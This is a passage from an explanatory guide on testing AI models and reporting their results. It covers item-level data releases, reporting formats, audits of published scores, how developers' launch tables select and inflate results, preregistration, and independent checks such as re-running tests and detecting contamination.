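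The office should decide before the first run which failures count as wrong answers. If an applicant would also have seen an error message, the failure should count as a wrong answer. If its own network went down, the office can repeat the request, as long as it follows the same rule for every system and records the retry. It should remove names and case details from the raw outputs before sharing them.

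A colleague who had no part in the test can then try to run 50 of the enquiries using only the record. If the colleague has to ask about something, that information belongs in the record.

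## What a report of results should contain

A colleague can use the run record to repeat System A's test, but most people who need the results will rely on a report a page or two long. If the report gives only the average of 88.9%, a manager at the second office can't tell that System A would get just 74% of that office's enquiries right.

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues called for reports to break performance down by the features of the test cases that are likely to affect it, and for testers to release the results for each test item.

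### What each demand lets a reader do

With a breakdown by language, the manager can multiply the accuracy for each language by that language's share of the second office's enquiries, then add the results to get the 74%. A developer can also use a breakdown to find what to fix. Burnell and colleagues describe a test of spatial reasoning in which systems did much worse on problems about boundaries than on problems about "top" and "bottom".

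Whoever writes the report chooses the breakdowns and may leave out one that a reader needs. With item-level results, readers can make their own breakdowns. They can also check the marks, rescore every system if they find a faulty official answer, and compare two systems question by question. Comparing System A and System B this way nearly halved the margin of error on System A's lead.

Individual results sometimes show that a system succeeds for the wrong reasons. One program was excellent at classifying pictures of ships and horses but relied on the backgrounds and on watermarks naming the source of the image. Individual results can also show errors that an overall result hides. One AI system was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists, yet missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the overall result might replace a radiologist with the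 AI, but the missed cases are a reason to use both.

Few researchers have released such data. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results.

### The case for a standard release

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that published scores should come with item-level results in a shared format whenever law and ethics allow. They built an archive called OpenEval to show that this is feasible. It now holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test questions, although the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. Each entry includes the original question, the input the model received, the model's settings, its response and the score.

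A shared format matters because some checks need results from dozens of models, more than most testers have. One is *item discrimination*, the correlation across models between the score on one question and the total score on all the others. The correlation is clearly positive for a question that works well, because models that do well on the rest of the test tend to get it right. A correlation near or below zero may mean that the official answer is wrong, the wording is ambiguous or the question tests something else.

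Jiang and colleagues calculated this correlation for 567 MMLU questions using 66 models. It was 0.84 for one question, but on others, some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse than weaker models. They repeated the analysis with 72 newer models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor whose questions experts had reviewed. A smaller share of its questions did poorly at separating stronger models from weaker ones, but many were too easy for these models.

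Another analysis found a possible fault in a whole test, a bAbI benchmark task meant to measure simple deduction with questions such as what Emily fears if Emily is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. The researchers clustered the questions by which models got them right. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one cluster, 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another, and nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" questions fell into a third. If the task measured only deduction, the animal in the answer wouldn't matter. Part of some models' scores may therefore come from a tendency to name particular animals.

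A tester can use these statistics to choose which questions to read first, but must read the questions to find out what is wrong with them. Many models were trained on similar data or were built from one another, so 66 models provide less evidence than 66 unrelated ones would.

### What the main formats ask for

Testers who want to write a fuller report can choose from several formats, of which model cards are the most widely adopted. Model cards describe a model's intended use, its results by group, and the data and measures used to test it.

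*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for developers' reports on whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. It includes the number of questions, the exact model version, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It also includes what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements over the interpretation. A report that compares the model with people should describe those people, because "above human average" means little otherwise.

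Readers also need to know about changes to a published test. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, that replaced the original multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but its scores can't be compared with those on the original. A report can satisfy the STREAM checklist and still describe a bad test, because STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting.

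*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a file format for a single run of a test. The format records who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means, including whether higher is better, because 0.31 could be a good score for toxicity and a poor one for programming. It also labels results as *first-party* if the developer reported them and *third-party* if somebody else did. An optional second file holds the results for each test item.

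Few of the fields are required, so the collection can include old and incomplete results. It also keeps conflicting results. Testers have reported MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for the same LLaMA model because they used different harnesses, and the collection keeps both scores with their details.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and shows readers what is missing. The format is based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who produce or use evaluations. Technical readers can see exactly which settings are missing, while others get a plain sentence saying that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model.

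| Format | What one report describes | Results by group | Item-level results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A model | Yes | No |
| STREAM | A chemical or biological test of a model | Not on the checklist | One example question and response |
| Every Eval Ever | One run of a test | Not required | Optional file |
| Evaluation Card | A published score and its benchmark | Not required | Not required |

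A tester who fills in only one of these can still leave out what a benefits office most needs. MINIMAR, a proposed minimum standard for reporting on medical AI, has a similar gap. Burnell and colleagues suggested that it also ask for breakdowns and for an explanation of how the developer calculated any average.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. Its voluntary practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. When the international network NAAIMES (2026) issued guidance in July, it still linked to that draft. In a comment on the draft, *NIST benchmark reliability*, Princeton researchers argue that evaluators should also make reliability an objective, because accuracy alone isn't enough.

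NIST's companion document AI 800-3, published in February 2026, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. A report should state which one its margin describes. In the earlier example of 400 Vietnamese enquiries and one run, the margin is 3.1 points for System A's long-run accuracy on those 400 enquiries, but 4.8 points for its accuracy on all enquiries like them, which is the figure the office needs. NIST recommends estimating this second margin with statistical models that account for the difficulty of each question. In tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, this approach often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

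### How complete published results are

In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues audited 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They took the results from the Every Eval Ever collection, matched different names for the same model, benchmark or metric, and used software to check which fields had entries.

For an ordinary test, the audit checked for only two of the settings an outsider would need to rerun it: the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For a test of an AI agent, it also checked for the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one required field. The maximum number of tokens was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent result included the evaluation's plan or limits.

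Developers' own results included the least information. The collection had results from both the developer and an independent tester for 180 model-benchmark pairs. For these pairs, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the independent testers' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

A setting counts as missing if it is absent from the collection, even if the developer disclosed it somewhere else, so the 96.5% may overstate how many testers did not disclose these settings. This could also explain part of the difference between developers and independent testers, if independent testers more often contributed their logs. But a result can pass this check without its prompts, so the share of results that nobody could repeat from these entries alone is probably higher than 96.5%.

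The audit also checked each benchmark's documentation for 28 fields, such as its purpose and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of them, or about three. The median is this low mainly because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database that supplies most of the fields. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description had 93% of the fields and the rest had 11%. The original papers for benchmarks without a description may be much more informative.

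Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had a result from only one party. That party was often independent of the model's developer, and only 27 of the 213 results for GPT-5 came from its developer. Results that only the developer had reported were most common on tests of agents (15.1%) and rare on safety tests (0.8%).

The remaining 1.8% is about 900 pairs. Reuel and colleagues flagged two scores as divergent if they differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They give two very different rates:

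| What they counted | Total | Divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of model and benchmark with several reporters | About 900 | 7.2%, or about 65 |
| Groups of scores on one metric from several organisations | 181 | 51.9%, or 94 |

The most likely explanation is that most of the 900 pairs had no metric that two organisations had both reported, so there were no scores to compare. If so, the 51.9% is the better estimate of how often comparable scores differ, but it is based on only 181 groups, which aren't a random sample of published results.

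Some of the differences are large. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, that range from 84.7% to 98.9%. One organisation reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and another reported 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may have tested different models. The software's mistakes in matching names could also have produced false conflicts. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names, the software had correctly matched 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks.

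The fixed 5% threshold also ignores sampling noise. Suppose two teams test the same system, whose true accuracy is 80%, on different random sets of 200 questions. Their scores will differ by more than 5 points about a fifth of the time. With 10,000 questions each, a gap of 3 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but the audit wouldn't flag it. The audit also overrepresents English benchmarks and the largest models, so it is a weaker guide to how testers report results in Vietnamese.

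### Objections to releasing item-level results

Releasing a test's questions can make later results unreliable by causing *contamination*, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. If System A's vendor trains it on the office's 1,000 enquiries and their correct answers, System A will do better on those enquiries next year, whether or not it has become better at helping applicants.

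Jiang and colleagues reply that a public list of test questions helps developers remove them from training data and helps outsiders investigate suspicious scores. But the removal depends on developers doing the filtering, and a suspicious pattern doesn't prove contamination. Their practical safeguards are more convincing. A tester can keep some questions secret and compare scores on them with scores on equally difficult public ones. It can also restrict access to registered researchers or delay publication. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established how well these safeguards will work over time. The benefits office can easily delay publication by drawing new enquiries for each test and releasing only the old ones.

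Privacy is a harder problem for the office. Applicants write about illnesses, debts and relatives, and removing their names may not stop a neighbour from recognising them. The office could publish each mark with the language, topic and device but without the text of the enquiry. Readers could then regroup the results and compare systems, though they couldn't check the marks. An outside auditor could check them by reading the enquiries at the office. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for dangerous information, in which the developer shows the details to an independent body and publishes that body's statement.

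Releasing results also takes work, but less than running the test. The answers already exist, so the tester only has to clean, convert, check and upload them. Every Eval Ever has programs that convert the logs of three common harnesses. Labelling the features of each case takes longer, and somebody has to pay for a shared archive every year. Researchers may also fear that others will publish findings from their data first. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving each set of results an identifier that others can cite, so the people who produced it get credit.

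### A one-page report on System A

The first office's report could read as follows, with all entries invented. The margins are for 95% confidence and apply to all 20,000 enquiries the sample represents.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | System A, version `system-a-2026-11-30`, with search of the office's published rules |
| Tester | The benefits office (third-party), without the vendor's involvement |
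| Question | How often does System A correctly answer enquiries about eligibility, documents and deadlines? |
| Test cases | 1,000 of the 20,000 enquiries from October to December 2026, drawn at random within each language |
| Runs | Five, from 18 to 22 January 2027. Caseworkers marked the first, which supplies the results below. An automatic judge marked all five to measure consistency. |

| Group | Answers marked | Right | Margin |
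|---|---|---|---|
| All enquiries, weighted to the office's mix | 1,000 | 88.9% | ±2.6 |
| English | 300 | 92% | ±3.1 |
| Spanish | 300 | 82% | ±4.3 |
| Vietnamese | 400 | 60% | ±4.8 |
| Vietnamese on a phone | 220 | 52% | ±6.6 |
| Phone, all languages | 450 | 86% | ±4.4 |
| Computer, all languages | 550 | 91% | ±3.1 |
| Eligibility | 560 | 77% | ±5.5 |
| Documents and deadlines | 440 | 94% | ±2.6 |
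| Limited schooling | 0 | Not tested | |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Marking errors | Other caseworkers marked 100 answers per language again. The first markers had rejected 12% of right answers in Vietnamese and 2% in English and Spanish. Correcting for all marking errors gives about 94% in English, 83% in Spanish and 66% in Vietnamese. |
| Consistency | According to the judge, System A was right in all five runs on 88% of English enquiries, 73% of Spanish ones and 41% of Vietnamese ones. |
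| Failures | 31 timeouts in 5,000 requests, 19 of them in Vietnamese. A retry fixed 22, and the other nine counted as wrong. |
| Other breakdowns | The office tried 40. Answers about changes of household looked weakest, and the office will test them on new enquiries. |
| Conclusion | System A is not accurate enough in Vietnamese. The office had decided before the test to conclude this if the whole interval was below 80%. |
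| Not covered | Whether applicants take the right next step, and how well System A serves people with limited schooling |
| Access to data | The marks, with language, topic and device, and the run record are public. Auditors can read the enquiries and answers at the office. |

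## How developers' summaries select results

The benefits office's one-page report has a row for every group on its fixed list, including those that System A served badly. A vendor selling System A would be tempted to drop some of those rows, and it could mislead buyers without printing a single false number:

| What the vendor does | What it could print about System A |
|---|---|
| Chooses which tests to show | 94% on documents and deadlines, with no mention of eligibility |
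| Publishes the best of many attempts | The best of ten runs in Vietnamese |
| Compares its best configuration with a rival's ordinary one | System A at its highest reasoning effort, System B at its default |
| Averages away a weak group | 88.9% overall |
| States a conclusion stronger than the evidence | "Ready for multilingual public services" |
| Corrects the figures after the headlines | New numbers the next day, with no note of what changed |

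There is a documented case of each.

### Choosing which tests to show

Choosing which results to report can make a worthless method look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with a mock report on a useless way of classifying data recorded over time. The numbers are real, but the method beats the baseline on all twenty reported datasets because the researchers picked them after seeing the results. A reader of such a report can't tell when its writers chose the datasets.

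Developers of language models also leave out whole subjects. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, read 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. They scored the coverage of seven subjects, including bias, harmful content, privacy and differences in performance between groups. A report got 0 for not mentioning a subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and independent ones 2.64.

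Part of this gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for independent studies of these seven subjects, so they would not have found a study that covered none of them, but they counted a developer's report even if it covered none. The developers' low scores are still informative without the comparison. On differences in performance between groups, OpenAI averaged 1.18, Google 1.33, Meta 0.75 and Anthropic 0.67. An office looking in the developers' reports for results in Vietnamese would often have found a vague mention or nothing.

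The researchers also interviewed ten people who work for developers. One said that developers often run an evaluation only if it supports sales, affects business metrics or is legally required. Another said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Harmful content got the most consistent coverage, which interviewees linked to companies' fear for their reputations. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are. The newest reports in the study date from 2025.

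### Choosing the best of many attempts

Suppose a developer tests several variants of a model that are all equally good, and each score has a standard error of 1 point. The highest score will probably belong to a lucky variant:

| Variants tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess of the best score, in points | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

In general, the expected best score is

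$$a + c_k \times \mathrm{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $a$ is the true accuracy, $c_k$ is the number in the table for $k$ variants, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the variants' errors. The table assumes that $\rho$ is zero. If all the variants answer the same questions, an easy set raises every score together and doesn't help any one variant to win, so the excess is smaller. It doesn't disappear, though. Repeated runs of System A on the same 400 Vietnamese enquiries would vary by about 1.6 points, so the best of ten runs would come out at about 62.4% instead of 60%.

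The best-known dispute over this practice concerns LMArena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten in early 2025. The site published scores only for models the developers released. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

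To measure the effect, the researchers entered one model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between the two scores. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine in between. The researchers also simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

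Arena, the site's operator, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It also said private testing was open to every developer under a policy published in March 2024. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation does not distinguish between picking a lucky variant and picking a truly better one, and that a benchmark is supposed to help developers find better variants.

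Arena is right about the size of the noise. The two identical entries had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies standard errors of about 11, so the 17-point gap between them could easily be chance. But a developer who can see both scores and publish one will tend to publish the higher one, even if it is higher only by chance. New votes correct the inflated score, and Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the published score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

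New votes don't remove the advantage of having more variants to choose from. A developer that enters 27 variants rather than one can release whichever the site's visitors like best, even if they like it for reasons that matter little elsewhere. The blogger Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response didn't address this point. He added that the unpublished scores would have shown how well each company was doing at building useful models.

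Scores at the top of a leaderboard are inflated even if every developer enters only one model, because ranking favors models that scored well partly by luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the inflation by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models on each sample, and measuring how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. Among 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, two shared the lead with 79.2%, which the researchers estimate is 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

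Larger tests reduce the problem slowly, because halving the excess takes about four times as many tasks. A developer can avoid the problem without enlarging the test by choosing a variant on half the tasks and reporting its score on the other half.

### Comparing unlike configurations

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its launch table lists Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, as 99.9%, next to 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Many news outlets repeated the comparison. One of them, TNW, later explained in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's score came from the provider's harness and Sol's from the standard one. With the standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

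OpenAI states in a footnote on its page that Astra ran with a harness that "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but doesn't mention that Sol ran without those changes. OpenAI had reported in July that two such settings tripled its scores on this benchmark, so it had reason to expect a large effect. In the same row, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2%. According to TNW, Opus 5 later cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

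A similar problem arose with OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024, OpenAI's Mark Chen announced that o3 could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", while every model then available solved less than 2%. When o3 was released the following April, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, found that it solved about 10%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why the scores differed: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing per problem, or tested on a different set of problems (180 instead of 290). The model had also changed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* cites ARC Prize's finding that every released version of o3 used less computing than the version ARC Prize had tested before the launch. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed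 and "real-world use cases". Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs, so outsiders can't tell how much each difference affected the scores.

OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, so the company had not hidden it. But the headline compared o3 at its most expensive with rivals' ordinary products, and customers never got that version of o3. Readers in December didn't know that OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and has the solutions to all but 50. Readers needed to know this to judge the score, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the questions.

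A comparison can also mislead by understating the baseline score. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt by Chandak and colleagues to replicate seven papers, each reporting that a training method had improved a model's reasoning. The replicators did not find the improvements. The papers had reported much lower scores for the models before this training than other researchers had measured.

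### Averages and conclusions

OpenAI's launch table gives Astra 61.2 and Sol 60.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The scores are close, but TNW reports that Astra's hallucination rate on one of Artificial Analysis's tests fell from 92% to 51%, and that Astra did worse than Sol on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. A bank choosing a model for its help desk would need the banking result, which the average doesn't show. OpenAI's launch tables also have no row for any language or group of users, so the benefits office couldn't use them to find out how Astra does in Vietnamese.

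Some of the page's conclusions go further than its tables support. OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". In its coding table, Astra leads in three of the six rows and trails Claude Fable 5 in the other three, by 0.2 to 0.4 points. One of those three rows, an index, has no entry for the newer Claude Fable 5.1, which led it with 70 to Astra's 67, according to TNW. That score may not have been available when OpenAI prepared the table. The evidence supports calling Astra one of the best models for software engineering.

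TNW also reports that OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize, which built the test, called the result a milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize had warned at its launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

### Figures that changed after the headlines

Forlini compared archived copies of Astra's launch page and found that OpenAI had changed five metrics within about three hours (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). The last column shows the metrics on OpenAI's page two days after the launch.

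| Test | Model | First version | By 5:20 p.m. | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination test (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
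| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The changes to the first two tests and to Terminal-Bench made Astra look better against the other models, while the other two changes reduced its lead. OpenAI then reversed the largest changes. The remaining ones raised Astra's score by 0.2 points on one test and the scores of Anthropic's models by 1.5 and 1.9 points on another, so the final page is slightly more favorable to Anthropic than the first version. But on the evening of the launch, the page listed a hallucination rate for Astra that was less than half the rate OpenAI now reports.

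OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Noise could explain even Fable 5.1's drop of almost ten points, from 87.8% to 78%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the test has 43 problems, two of them public, and the two scores correspond to 36 and 32 of the remaining 41. But if two runs can differ by four problems, a developer should publish both or their average, and explain any later switch.

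In a footnote, OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% on ExploitBench to a 300-turn limit that real customers wouldn't face, and reports 11.5% for a run that hit fewer limits. Astra's 39% is about seven times the first score and a little over three times the second. The hallucination test is harder to judge. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that Astra's system card, the longer technical report, doesn't even give the number of test items.

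### Developers' reasons

Direct evidence that a developer meant to inflate its scores is rare. In one case, Meta denied in 2025 that it had artificially boosted Llama 4's scores, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Reuel and Hardy suspect that companies rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers, while Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that settings and grading normally keep changing in the last days before a launch. Readers usually can't tell which happened, but they don't need to, because the best of ten equally good variants scores on average 1.5 standard errors too high whether the developer chose it to deceive or wanted to release its best model.

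Developers' reasons for summarising selectively justify only part of the practice. A launch page has to be short, but it can link to a full table. Publishing test questions risks contamination, and unreleased models may need to stay anonymous, but developers can still disclose how many questions they asked and how many variants they tried.

The strongest reason for giving Astra the memory features that customers can switch on is that a test should run the product as customers use it, but this applies equally to Sol. That principle is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's note under its tables that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", because a customer who uses one setting for everything may not get the highest score on each test.

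### Registering a plan in advance

A developer can prevent much of this selection by *preregistration*, or publishing a dated plan before running the tests. The plan would list every test, how many variants the developer will try and how it will choose among them, the settings for its own system and for rivals, the groups it will report, and the results that would change its conclusion. Readers could then see if the developer had dropped a test or changed a harness. The developer could still depart from the plan, for example after finding a broken grader, as long as it reported the change.

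Medicine offers some evidence that registering a trial's main outcome in advance limits selective reporting. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register. Other things also changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

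Preregistration poses an extra difficulty with AI developers, because they can run a model on a test many times before registering anything. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses a similar problem among researchers who use language models to label data and could adjust the prompt until they get the finding they want. It proposes that researchers register the whole procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that nobody could have tuned the procedure to that model.

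The researchers tried this on two questions where they knew there was nothing to find. One was how many peer reviews AI wrote in 2020, before the public had such tools. With the model available before registration, seven of their configurations produced a false finding. With the next model, six of those seven no longer did.

A developer already has its model when it registers a test plan, so the test questions should be ones that don't exist yet. For example, System A's vendor could register a plan in March and test on enquiries that reach the office in April. The vendor could still fill the plan with easy tests, so someone also has to read it critically.

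Researchers and developers have few incentives so far to register their evaluation plans in advance. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI journals and conferences don't require it. Under the STREAM checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, a report gets full credit only if it states whether the developer registered in advance how it would interpret the results. A developer can register publicly, or with a credible third party to keep the plan confidential until launch.

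### Questions to put to a launch table

1. Which tests did the developer run but not show? If it doesn't provide a full list, the table shows what the system does well, not how well it does in general.
2. How many variants, runs and settings did the developer try, and did it choose among them using the same questions? If it doesn't say, a lead of one or two standard errors may come from the choice alone.
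3. Did every system in the row have the same harness, reasoning effort and limits? If not, look for a matched comparison from whoever runs the benchmark.
4. Can a customer buy the version tested, with those settings, and at what price?
5. Why are some cells empty? A rival may have refused the questions, or nobody may have tested it, or it may have won.
6. Which languages, groups and types of task does each average include, and where are their separate results?
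7. What result would have led the developer to a different conclusion, and did it commit to that before the test?
8. Have any figures changed since the launch, and did the developer explain why? Save a dated copy of the page before relying on it.

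## Checking reported results independently

The benefits office can ask System A's vendor those questions, but it would then be relying on the vendor's answers. It can rely on them less if someone other than the vendor checks the result, though what that person can find depends on how much access they have. The table lists the checks from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What the checker needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
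|---|---|---|---|
| Re-score the released outputs | Questions, answers and marks | Wrong marks, faulty official answers, mistakes in the arithmetic | Invented or hand-picked outputs |
| Run the same test again | The test, the harness and access to the model | Lucky runs, undisclosed settings, a changed model | Training on the test questions |
| Test on fresh or private cases | Access to the model, new cases and people to mark them | Scores that hold only for the old questions | The cause of any drop |
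| Inspect the training data | The data, or a full list of its sources | Test questions and close copies | Reworded copies, if the search is crude |
| Work inside the developer | Staff on site, internal documents, unreleased models | Omitted tests, weak safeguards, private findings that differ from the public ones | Whatever the developer withholds |
| Prove which model produced the result | Special hardware or mathematical proofs | Swapped models and altered outputs | Bad questions, bad marking, contamination |

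A stronger check doesn't replace the weaker ones. A technical proof could establish that System A gave the 1,000 answers, but the score would still be wrong if the caseworkers had marked them incorrectly. Few published scores have been checked even by a second run. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs they audited.

### Re-scoring and re-running

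An auditor with the 1,000 enquiries, answers and marks can recount the total in minutes and re-mark a random sample in a day or two. But if the vendor ran the test ten times and released the best run, these checks would not reveal it, because every mark in that run could be correct.

Epoch AI checks reported results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by comparing the scores that developers report with those from its own standardised runs. A mismatch doesn't show which score is right, because the two sides may have used different harnesses. On ARC-AGI-3, a change of harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points.

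Reusing the same questions also makes this comparison more precise. Suppose System A's score on each enquiry varies between runs, with an average variance of 0.05. The standard error of the gap between two runs on the same 1,000 enquiries is then √(2 × 0.05 / 1,000), or 1.0 percentage point. If each run uses a different set of 1,000 enquiries, the standard error is about 1.5 points.

### A lower score on fresh cases

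Suppose the vendor reports 88.9% on 1,000 enquiries, and the office finds 84.9% on 1,000 fresh ones. The two scores have standard errors of 0.99 and 1.13 points, so the gap of 4.0 points has a standard error of √(0.99² + 1.13²), or 1.5. A gap of 4.0 points or more would occur by chance alone less than 1% of the time. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from 1.0 to 7.0 points. If the office had collected only 200 fresh enquiries, the standard error would have been 2.7, and the same gap could easily have been due to chance.

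System A therefore does worse under the office's test than under the vendor's. It would be a mistake to conclude that the vendor cheated, because several ordinary differences could produce the whole gap:

| Possible cause | What it would take | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A different mix of languages | Vietnamese rises from 5% to 17.5% of enquiries, at the expense of English | Weight the fresh enquiries to the old mix |
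| Stricter marking | The office's markers reject 4.5% of the right answers that the vendor's accepted | Have the same people mark both sets without knowing which is which |
| A changed system | An update, or a harness that drops earlier messages | Run the old enquiries again |
| Harder questions | A new benefit rule that confuses every assistant | Test another system on both sets |
| Advantage on the old questions | The vendor trained or tuned System A on them | Rule out the other causes, then inspect the training data |

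Publishing the best of ten runs would explain only about 1 point of the gap, given the run-to-run variance above.

Suppose System A still gets about 89% on the old enquiries, and neither the mix nor the marking explains the gap. Either the fresh enquiries are harder or System A has some advantage on the old ones. System B can help separate these effects, as long as its developer never had the old enquiries. If System B scores 0.5 points lower on the fresh set, difficulty probably accounts for about that much, which leaves 3.5 points of the gap unexplained. If the two systems get different marks on 10% of the enquiries in each set, the margin of error on the 3.5 points is 2.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The vendor may only have adjusted its prompts until System A handled the old enquiries correctly, which is common in software development but makes the 88.9% a poor forecast.

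### Contamination

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measured how contamination affects scores by training dozens of language models on text containing varying numbers of copies of a test. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size. According to the trend the researchers fitted, even one copy let models predict the test more accurately than any amount of training on clean text could.

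Outsiders who can't see the training data have to infer contamination from how the model behaves. One method is to show a model the beginning of a test problem and see whether it can supply the rest. Researchers gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models the first 60% of each problem from a mathematics test. The Decoder reports that the models' scores fell sharply on new problems, and that the researchers attributed much of the models' apparent progress in mathematics to memorisation. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which adds other questions from the same dataset to the prompt as examples. These usually make a model more confident about a dataset it hasn't seen, but may make it less confident about one it was trained on, because they disrupt what it has memorised.

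Many researchers treat a drop in score on questions written after a model's training ended as a sign of contamination. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) re-examines that inference. The drop could have other causes, since newer questions may be harder or cover recent events. A model that can search the web can also find a test's published answers while taking the test, which inspecting its training data would not reveal.

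If the training data are available, the simplest check is to search them for long runs of words that also appear in the test. This misses paraphrased or translated questions, although training on a paraphrase can teach a model the answer just as well.

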